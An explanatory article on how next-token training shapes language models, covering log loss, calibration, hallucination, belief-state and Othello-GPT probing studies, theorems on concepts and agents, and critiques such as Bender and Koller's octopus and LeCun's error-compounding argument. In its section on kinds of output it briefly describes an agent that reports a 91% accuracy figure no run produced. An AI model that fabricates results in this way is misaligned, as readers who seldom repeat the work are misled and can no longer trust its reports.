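# Next-token prediction and the reliability of language models in factual and scientific work

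## What next-token prediction trains and what counts as a world model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Developers first train the network by feeding it trillions of words and adjusting it until it predicts each next piece of text well. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots and research tools on these models. People use these products to look up facts, predict the results of experiments, prove theorems, and run and write up whole studies. Researchers disagree about whether training on prediction gives a model an accurate picture of the things the text describes, and about how far people can rely on its output if it doesn't.

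### Tokens and the training objective

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. According to Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), English tokens mostly match whole words, while the twelve words of a German title by Einstein break into 27 tokens. In the textbook's example, which limits the vocabulary to four words, a model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Answering a question works the same way. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

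Training uses real text, where the next token is already there to check against. At each position the network outputs its probabilities, and the training program looks up the one for the token that actually came next. Call it $p$. The loss at that position is $-\log p$, which is 0 when $p$ is 1, about 0.7 when $p$ is one half and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01 (with natural logarithms). The quantity that training lowers is the average over all $T$ positions:

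$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The program then adjusts every weight in the network slightly, in the direction that reduces $L$. Jurafsky and Martin explain that during training the network always receives the true preceding text, even where its own top prediction was wrong. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later predictions.

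A small example shows what this loss favours. Suppose that sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" go on with "Canberra" 70% of the time, "Sydney" 20% and "Melbourne" 10%. (The figures are invented.) A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80. Other choices do worse:

| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Average loss |
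|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.40 |

Under the logarithmic score, overconfidence and hedging both do worse on average than an honest forecast. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities get the best expected score. As *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) puts it, under a proper rule "honesty is the best policy". Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the score were simply the probability given to the token that appeared, the honest forecast would average 0.54 and a forecast of 100% Canberra would average 0.70, so a model would score best by overstating its confidence. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) adds the practical reason for using the logarithm. It is the only strictly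 proper rule that needs just the probability of what actually appeared, and computing a score over every possible passage of text is infeasible.

Honesty here means giving probabilities that match the text. A model that reaches 0.80 in the example has correctly learned that a fifth of these sentences name Sydney. If it then randomly draws "Sydney", its output is a false statement about Australia, even though it is a fair sample of what people write.

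Most long passages occur in the training data once or not at all, so the network can't count frequencies for them the way the example suggests. To predict well on those passages, it has to carry something over from the texts it has seen. The dispute about world models is about what the network carries over.

### Base models, post-training and tools

The network at the end of this first stage is a base model. It continues text, so if it is given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three steps: instruction tuning on a collection of requests with suitable responses; preference alignment, which favours the response that a human or another model chose over the one they rejected; and reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer. Instruction tuning still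 uses the next-token loss, so the distinction between a base model and a post-trained one is partly a convention. A product may also add tools, such as running a web search and placing the results in the text the model reads, or running code that the model wrote and returning the output.

Today's products use all three, which makes it hard to tell what next-token prediction contributes. A chatbot may answer correctly because it retrieved a web page, or wrongly because later training favoured guessing. Researchers who want to isolate next-token prediction therefore test base models directly, or train small networks from scratch on sequences whose source they fully control.

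A language model's calibration depends on its stage of training. A model is calibrated when the answers it gives 70% probability turn out right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why next-token training should produce this. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions and right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from its most likely answers would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy adjustment. They prove one link of this argument in full and support the others with weaker theorems. To test it, they sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Post-trained models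 were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. Earlier work surveyed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that post-training worsens calibration, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this can occur even while accuracy improves.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to give the correct answer, though. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to all 365 possible birthdays is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who wants the date.

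### What counts as a world model

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that the term "world model" covers everything from video generators to robot simulators. A fairly narrow sense is enough for language models. The state of a domain is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, such as the position of the pieces on a board. A world model consists of a map from the input so far to a state, and rules for how the state changes. It doesn't need to copy the world in full detail, just as a weather model doesn't need to include the colour of the rooftops.

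A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. Each token is a move: L for a step left, R for a step right, S for staying put. L is illegal at position 1, and R is illegal at position 5. The sequences "R", "S R" and "R R L" all leave the walker at position 2. A predictor respects state if it treats these three sequences alike, since the same sequences of moves can follow each one. It distinguishes states if it treats "R" and "R R" differently, because those end at positions 2 and 3.

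Checking only the next move does not show whether a predictor does either. The legal next moves are the same at positions 2, 3 and 4. Positions 2 and 3 differ only at the second step, because "L L" is legal from 3 but runs off the end from 2. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, yet when the columns are 1,000 disks high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

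Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test that gets around this and ran it on the five-position walker. They first trained networks on random walks by next-token prediction. Then they assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each position, trained the network further on a small sample of labelled walks, and checked how it labelled new ones. Repeating this over many random labellings shows which walks the network treats as alike. Every network's top prediction for the next move was always legal. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer (the design behind current language models) scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An older design, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. These are small networks in a toy domain, so the results are little guide to a commercial chatbot, but they do show that a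 network can always predict a legal move without having a sound model of position.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) argues that behaviour alone does not show that a network has a world model. A program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up every move sequence in a table, but in the paper's view it seems unhelpful to say that the table models the game. Li and colleagues therefore look inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given quantity, such as a walker's position, from the network's internal activations. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the position from a record of the moves alone. Researchers often also alter the activations and check that the output changes to match, which tests whether the network uses the information or just contains it.

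Li and colleagues add the condition that an equally simple function must not be able to read the quantity directly from the input. The walker example fails this condition because illegal moves never occur, so the position is always one plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which a linear probe could compute from the raw sequence. A successful probe for position would therefore prove nothing about what the network had learned. Their definition also requires less than the two-part one above, since a network need only represent the current state. They leave the rules for how the state changes to later work.

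### Four kinds of output

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling a statement false requires specifying which world it is checked against: a source document, the real world, or the record of what an agent has done. In the paper's example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. Someone grading summaries would mark this as an error, but someone grading general knowledge would not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a hallucination about the real world. A leading open model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong.

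The easiest task for a model is to state a fact that someone has already written down, though its training text may not contain that fact. To be reliable enough, the model must have an error rate low enough for the intended use, and that limit is much stricter for drug doses than for a pub quiz. It must also decline to answer when it assigns its answer a low probability.

No text contains the result of an experiment that nobody has yet run, and some good forecasts of it will turn out wrong by chance. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster deserves trust. The probabilities should be calibrated, but someone who always quotes the base rate is calibrated too, so the forecasts should also beat those of a specialist or a simple base rate.

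How reliable a model must be at writing new proofs depends on who or what checks them. A model that fails 99 times in 100 can still be extremely useful if a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, is available to discard the failures. The same model is close to worthless if a human referee has to find each flaw by hand.

The last kind of output is a report of completed work, which is judged against the log of that work. If an agent writes that its method reached 91% accuracy and no run produced that figure, the claim is a fabrication, even if someone later runs the experiment and gets 91%. Readers seldom repeat the work, and a paper's whole conclusion can depend on one invented experiment, so the tolerable rate of fabrication is near zero, however accurate the other sentences are.

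These tasks depend on a world model to different degrees. A model can recall a recorded fact from memory alone, but to forecast in unfamiliar conditions it needs something like the rules for how the system changes. To report honestly on its work, an agent needs an accurate record of what it did, which knowledge of chemistry or physics can't provide.

There are four views, some of them compatible, on how far next-token prediction can go towards meeting these standards. The first is that a network can predict text well only by modelling the world the text describes. The second is that accurate prediction can rest on shortcuts, which work on familiar material and fail when conditions change. The third, a statistical view, is that even a very good predictor of text will state falsehoods, because some facts follow no pattern that it could learn in training. The fourth, a practical view, is that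 outside checks and later training can make the output reliable, whatever the base model lacks.

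## The view that predicting text requires modelling the world

The best-known argument for this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. He made it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Alan Thompson published the transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and plenty of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and says he will now name the criminal, and the task is to predict the next word.

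Grammar alone shows that the next word is a name, and simple word counts can narrow it to the characters in this book. To do better than guess among them, a predictor has to use the clues. Sutskever concluded that a network understands a text better as it gets better at predicting words like this one. He called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network trained to predict it learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting a token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

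Sutskever also had some evidence. An early OpenAI network, trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, developed a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Later networks trained on text alone could report that red is closer to orange than to blue. He didn't claim that this made the models reliable. In the same conversation he said that a base model continues text as a random web page would, that a truthful assistant needs additional training, and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to the models' usefulness.

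The novel shows what good prediction would require in one case, but not how strongly training pushes a network towards meeting that requirement. The easiest way to measure this is to treat prediction as compression.

### Prediction as compression

Any program that assigns probabilities to the next token can also compress text, by a method called arithmetic coding. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes the procedure. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the token that actually came next, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and so on. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text. A token with a probability of 1/8 cuts the interval to an eighth of its width, and it then takes three more binary digits,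 or bits, to pick out a number inside it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the general formula. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared at position $t$, a text of $T$ tokens compresses to about this many bits:

$$-\log_2 p_1 - \log_2 p_2 - \dots - \log_2 p_T$$

When a language model is used to compress text, the length of the compressed text is the ordinary training loss in bits, summed over the tokens instead of averaged. A network that lowers its loss therefore shortens the compressed text, which is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes current training as already having "a maximum-compression objective". In 1996, Schmidhuber and Heil had already compressed text with a neural network that predicted characters, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026).

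Using a rule can save many bits. Suppose a file contains a million sums such as 37 + 45 = 82, with both numbers between 10 and 99. The answers range from 20 to 198, so there are 179 possibilities. A predictor that uses only this range gives each one a probability of 1/179 and needs about 7.5 bits per answer, or 7.5 million bits for all the answers. A predictor that can add needs almost no bits for the answers, and a program for addition is very short. So far, the example supports Sutskever's argument.

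But a predictor could also store a table of all 8,100 possible sums. The table takes up about 61,000 bits, so a predictor that uses it still saves more than 99% as many bits as one that adds. With ten-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible sums, which no table can hold, so only the rule helps. A rule therefore compresses text much better than a table only when there are too many cases to memorise. The training loss also doesn't count the space taken up by the network's weights, so if a table fits, the loss doesn't favour the rule over it.

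The same arithmetic applies to the detective novel. If there are eight equally likely suspects, working out the culprit saves 3 bits. Encoding a novel of 100,000 tokens might take 300,000 bits (a made-up but reasonable figure), so solving the crime reduces the loss on that book by a thousandth of a percent. A network would have to learn the skill from thousands of such small savings, or from other texts where the same kind of inference is useful more often. It may well do so, since the same reasoning about motives and opportunities also helps to predict court reports and gossip. Still, a model of the world reduces the loss in proportion to how often it changes the next-token prediction, regardless of how much the answer matters to a reader.

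Language models compress text very well. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* cites a result in which Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, beat standard tools such as gzip by a wide margin. The decoder needs its own copy of the network, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so this is a poor way to store a few files. Nobody has a theorem that takes a real network's compression rate and returns a guarantee about what the network has learned. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* surveys the known links between prediction and compression and finds that they hold for idealised predictors but don't yet give guarantees for actual language models.

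### What an optimal predictor has to track

Researchers can say much more when they choose the process that generates the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on artificial languages produced by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine with a few internal states. At each step, it follows fixed probabilities to write a token and move to a new state, and a reader sees only the tokens. The simplest machine they describe writes 0, then 1, then a random choice of 0 or 1, and repeats.

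The machine's states are A (about to write 0), B (about to write 1) and C (about to write a random digit). A reader who starts in the middle of the sequence doesn't know the state, so the best starting point is a probability of 1/3 for each. If the first token the reader sees is 0, the machine was in A or C, because B never writes 0. A always writes 0, which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and C writes 0 half the time, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for C. The machine has since moved from A to B or from C to A, so the reader's new probabilities are 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C, and the next token will be 1 with probability 2/3.

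Shai and colleagues call such a set of probabilities a belief state. In general, if $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of chances that the machine writes token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then the updated belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, just adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Applying the rule to a few short sequences gives:

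| Tokens seen | A | B | C | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After either "0 1" or "1 0", the best prediction for the next token is an even chance of 0 or 1. The belief states differ, however, and this affects the prediction one step later. If the next token is a 1, the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case but equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two sequences as identical would predict the next token just as well, but would do worse on the one after it.

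The main theoretical argument is that, to predict optimally at every position, a predictor has to distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures, even if they agree on the next token. A recurrent network carries everything it has read forward in a single internal state, and an older theorem shows that this state must hold all the information about the past that helps to predict the future. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly, so it could in principle recompute this information at each position. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim that a transformer's internal state holds this information as a hypothesis, and test it.

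Their first test used a machine with three states and three tokens. The possible belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. They trained a transformer on the machine's sequences, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states, and the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence.

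The second test checks whether the network distinguishes beliefs that lead to the same next-token prediction. The machine writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. The distances between the beliefs read from the network closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). So the network had kept distinctions that didn't affect its immediate output. The researchers could find these distinctions only by combining the activations of all the layers, because the final layer had dropped much of the information that wasn't needed to predict the next token.

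These systems are tiny, with at most five hidden states. Shai and colleagues also point out that a hand-built transformer solves the second task without representing the beliefs linearly, so optimal prediction alone doesn't require the geometry that training produced. They did not test whether the network uses the beliefs it represents.

### From toy machines to ordinary text

A language has far too many hidden variables for a network to list every combination of them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a network represents several at once. They ran five independent three-state processes and merged their outputs into one token, so that nothing in the data revealed that there were five. The trained network used about 10 dimensions, the number needed to track each process separately, whereas tracking every combination of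 states would take 242.

When the researchers then linked the processes, the network still began by tracking them separately and added the missing dimensions only later in training. For a while, it represented the individual processes cleanly but misrepresented how they depend on each other. That could matter for scientific use, where questions are often about such dependence. Commercial models may not separate variables as cleanly, though. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes variables in such models as occupying overlapping parts of the activations.

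Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved the experiment closer to real language. As a small open model wrote ordinary prose, Jerpelea nudged its activations at every token in one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden variable set the direction. It usually stayed the same but occasionally moved to a neighbouring position on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a second network of 110 million weights from scratch to predict the resulting 100 million tokens.

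A probe on this second network accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal belief about the hidden variable. It picked the right position 58% of the time, against 76% for an observer with full knowledge of the process. The control is more revealing than the headline figure. A network trained on text in which the variable jumped to a random position, with no ring to learn, still reached 41% on the same documents. Most of the score thus comes from recognising the current state from its effects on the text, and only the last eight points from having learned how the state changes. In terms of the two-part definition of a world model, the first part is much easier to pick up than the second. (The ring did leave a trace. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight positions in a circle, the true order fitted the first network's activations best.)

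A model trained on real text provides similar evidence. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.2 lists of random whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the curve. Its activations lay along smooth curved surfaces, with one direction for the average and another for the spread. When the average suddenly jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions moved quickly to the new average and became more spread out, then took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A sensible statistician would respond in roughly the same way. But the model learned this two-parameter curve from the prompt, so the result is little evidence of what it stored during training.

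### What the theorems on concepts and agents assume

Two recent theorems try to get from good performance to learned structure without knowing the hidden machine in advance. The first is about concepts. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, treat text as the product of hidden variables such as topic, sentiment or gender, each with a limited set of values. Both the context $x$ and the next token depend on these variables. If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are all the possible combinations of their values, the theorem says that a well-trained network's final activations $f(x)$ satisfy

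$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

with a fixed matrix $A$ and vector $b$. In words, the activations are a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities that a reader should assign to each combination of concepts after reading the context. Theorists call this kind of result identifiability, because it concerns whether the data can pin down the hidden variables at all.

The proof assumes a network that predicts the next token as well as possible, which requires unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation. It also assumes a sufficiently varied vocabulary, and contexts that, together with the next token, almost determine the values of the concepts. Finally, it assumes that swapping one token for another, within the set of tokens the proof uses, barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. None of these assumptions is absurd, but the second and third are hard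 to check for real text.

The matrix $A$ also generally can't be inverted to recover the probabilities from the activations, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, while a network has only thousands of activations per layer. A related theorem in *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) separates the activations into individual concepts, but only if the context alone nearly determines those concepts. That condition fails just before the reveal in the detective novel, when an ordinary reader is still uncertain.

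Liu, Gong and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek model families. They took 27 pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, computed the difference in activations between the texts in each pair, and trained a linear classifier for each concept. Each classifier aligned far more closely with the difference for its own concept than with the others, as the theorem predicts. This is good evidence that models represent such concepts in a simple form, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the pattern could have other explanations.

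Even a perfect version of this result would apply only to the variables that generate text, which include the writer's beliefs. A network that correctly models a mistaken author will therefore predict the mistake.

The second theorem is about agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states. It can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that don't change. They suppose that for every goal made of up to $n$ steps, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out how the environment behaves. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate taken from the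 agent, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. For example, it can bet that it will get a certain outcome at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or that it will get it more than 30 times, and its first action shows which bet it has chosen. Raising the threshold until the agent switches bets shows roughly how often it will get the outcome, which gives an estimate of the probability. For an event with a true probability of one half, the estimate from a perfect agent is within 0.10 for goals of up to 51 steps and within 0.01 for goals of up to 5,001 steps. But if the true probability is one in a thousand, the error bound at 51 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so an agent can be excellent at such goals and have almost no information about rare outcomes.

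In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the environment accurately on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that the result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of their next action, because such an agent can be optimal even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

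Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now act at random and see only part of the environment, though it must succeed more than half as often as the best agent. The goals in the proof still refer to the true underlying state, and this limitation applies directly to systems that work through text. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

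The theorem assumes competence at long, goal-directed tasks. If a language model with tools is that competent in some domain, the theorem gives good reason to think that its behaviour encodes an accurate model of that domain. It gives no reason to think that next-token prediction produces this competence, and a base model that merely continues text isn't pursuing such goals.

### Reading the board inside Othello-GPT

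The most influential evidence from an actual network comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so one move can change squares far away. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) summarises the original 2023 study, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. One dataset had about 140,000 real games, and another had millions of games made of random legal moves. The network predicted the next move using 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose, and was never given the rules or a picture of the board.

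They then trained 64 probes, one per square, to tell from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on the same network before any training. These probes were two-layer networks, powerful enough to compute some of the board themselves, but the gap shows that training the network, rather than the probe, made the board readable. Simpler linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time.

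The researchers then tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activations so that the probe classified one square as a different colour, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves became legal for the edited board, including moves that had been illegal on the real one. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which the network can't have memorised from its training games.

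The failure of the linear probes was puzzling because networks usually work most easily with information that can be read off linearly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found the reason when he noticed neurons that responded to opposite colours on alternate moves. The network predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next, so the signal for black and white flips at every move and cancels out in a linear probe. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes had an error rate below 10%. Nanda could then change how the network represented a square by reversing the activations along a single direction. The network usually responded with moves suited to the new board, although he tried only individual cases and the edits took some tuning.

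Both results come from one small network. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, which they trained further on Othello games. After training on all the available random games, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. For their main test, they looked for a simple mapping between the internal representations of different models, rather than using probes. The representations were often very similar, with matches between board positions of up to 99% in some cases. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier work.

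Some of their other results are weaker. When models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 3% and 6% on random games and between 22% and 37% on real championship games, for which there was much less training data. Models that had first learned ordinary language often did worse at Othello than models of the same design trained from scratch. The similarity between models shows only that they arrived at the same solution, which could be a shortcut.

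### Places and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, whereas the Llama 2 models that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) had learned from ordinary text. They gave the models place names and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations. For place names not used in training the probes, the predicted coordinates formed a recognisable map of the world. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures lived and when news headlines appeared, and they generally worked better on larger models.

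This shows that text contains a lot of geographical information and that models store it in a convenient form. It is a weaker result than the one on Othello because places that are close together tend to appear in the same articles, so even crude word statistics can produce a rough map. A map of cities is also a set of fixed facts, with no rules for how anything changes. Richens and colleagues make this distinction by requiring a world model to predict the next state, and they cite both the Othello and the space-and-time probes as examples of a looser use of the term.

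### Objections to the probing evidence

The most common objection to probes is that they may find information the network never uses. Activations contain many correlated features, and a classifier will pick up whichever ones help it. The standard reply is to edit the activations and check whether the output changes. This works well for Othello, where editing the network's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts, so the representation is part of how the network produces its output.

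Edits have problems too, because a crude one can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own, and its response is then weaker evidence of how it normally works. Sarfati and colleagues tried to shift Llama's estimate of an average from 300 to 500 by pushing the activations in a straight line towards those for 700. The average moved, but the spread also grew, because the true path between the two states is curved. An edit that followed the curve mostly avoided this. Richens and colleagues raise the more basic worry that the test risks being circular, since expecting a network to respond sensibly to an edited state is close to assuming that it has a causal model. That objection seems too strong for the Othello experiment, where the network could have produced nonsense and didn't, but it does apply to probes used without edits.

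Another objection is that the network may represent the board without having learned a general rule for updating it. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (jylin04 et al., 2024) reports that Othello-GPT relies on many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might be that if a disc has just landed on a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, those neighbours now belong to the other player. The researchers found no single procedure for flipping discs. Defenders of the world-modelling view can reply that a collection of such rules can still track the board and how it changes. This holds for the kinds of position common in the training games, but the collection has gaps wherever training gave no reason to fill them, while the actual rule of Othello applies to any position. Tests by Vafa and colleagues on Othello and planetary orbits suggest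 that networks often fail to carry such structure over to new tasks.

The most important objection for science is that prediction rewards only distinctions that alter the text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this, in which a predictor may discard any detail of the past that doesn't affect its probabilities for the next token. This is compatible with the finding that Shai's networks kept such details, because a transformer can go back to the earlier tokens when a detail becomes relevant, and so can either keep the detail or drop it. To guarantee that a network keeps these details, researchers have to add something to the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), for instance, also trains the network to predict its own next internal state, and proves that under ideal conditions this state then contains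 everything needed to predict the future.

Details that never affect any text are a bigger problem, because no change to the network can recover them. Until the 1980s, doctors mostly wrote that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but the main cause is a bacterium. A network trained on everything doctors had written by 1975 would have lowered its loss by predicting "stress" as the cause. Training would have given it an excellent model of medical opinion without particularly favouring a correct model of the stomach.

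Sutskever would probably answer as he did about colours, that information about the world leaks into text slowly but there is a great deal of text. Some patients must have taken antibiotics for another illness and seen their ulcers heal, and some of their doctors must have written it down. Modelling the true cause of ulcers would then make a few sentences in a few case notes slightly easier to predict. By the same arithmetic as in the detective novel example, this would reduce the total prediction loss by only a handful of bits over trillions of tokens, far less than predicting what most doctors would say. So a model can learn a good deal from text about facts that appear in many kinds of writing, such as the layout of cities or the likeness of red and orange. It can learn very little where the evidence is scattered and the experts of the day were wrong, and nothing about a measurement that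 nobody has made.

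## The view that accurate prediction can rest on shortcuts

The ulcer example involved a fact that hardly affected what doctors wrote. Critics of the world-modelling view argue that a network might predict well without a sound model even when every prediction depends on the thing being modelled. Every turn in a taxi ride depends on the street map, for example, but a network might predict almost all the turns correctly by relying on regularities that happen to hold in its training data. Such a shortcut works until conditions change, and until then nobody can detect it by measuring how well the network predicts.

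### The case in principle

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can reply with praise because praise has followed similar messages before. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

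Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as a link between words and something outside language. Such a system could still give correct answers, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether it is reliable. The octopus in their thought experiment also had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas language models have learned from survival guides and wildlife leaflets, and current chatbots can answer at length when asked about using sticks against a bear. The story's narrower point is harder to dismiss, which is that the octopus predicted the messages well until the emergency, so its past success gave the islander no warning that it would fail.

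Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued from the way models generate text. On a slide for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. Reducing $e$ tenfold only allows answers ten times as long at the same success rate. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a later talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he proposed instead building systems that learn how the world works from sensory input such as video and use that knowledge to plan.

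Critics usually accept the formula's algebra but reject its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that the formula treats errors as independent and impossible to recover from. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes along.

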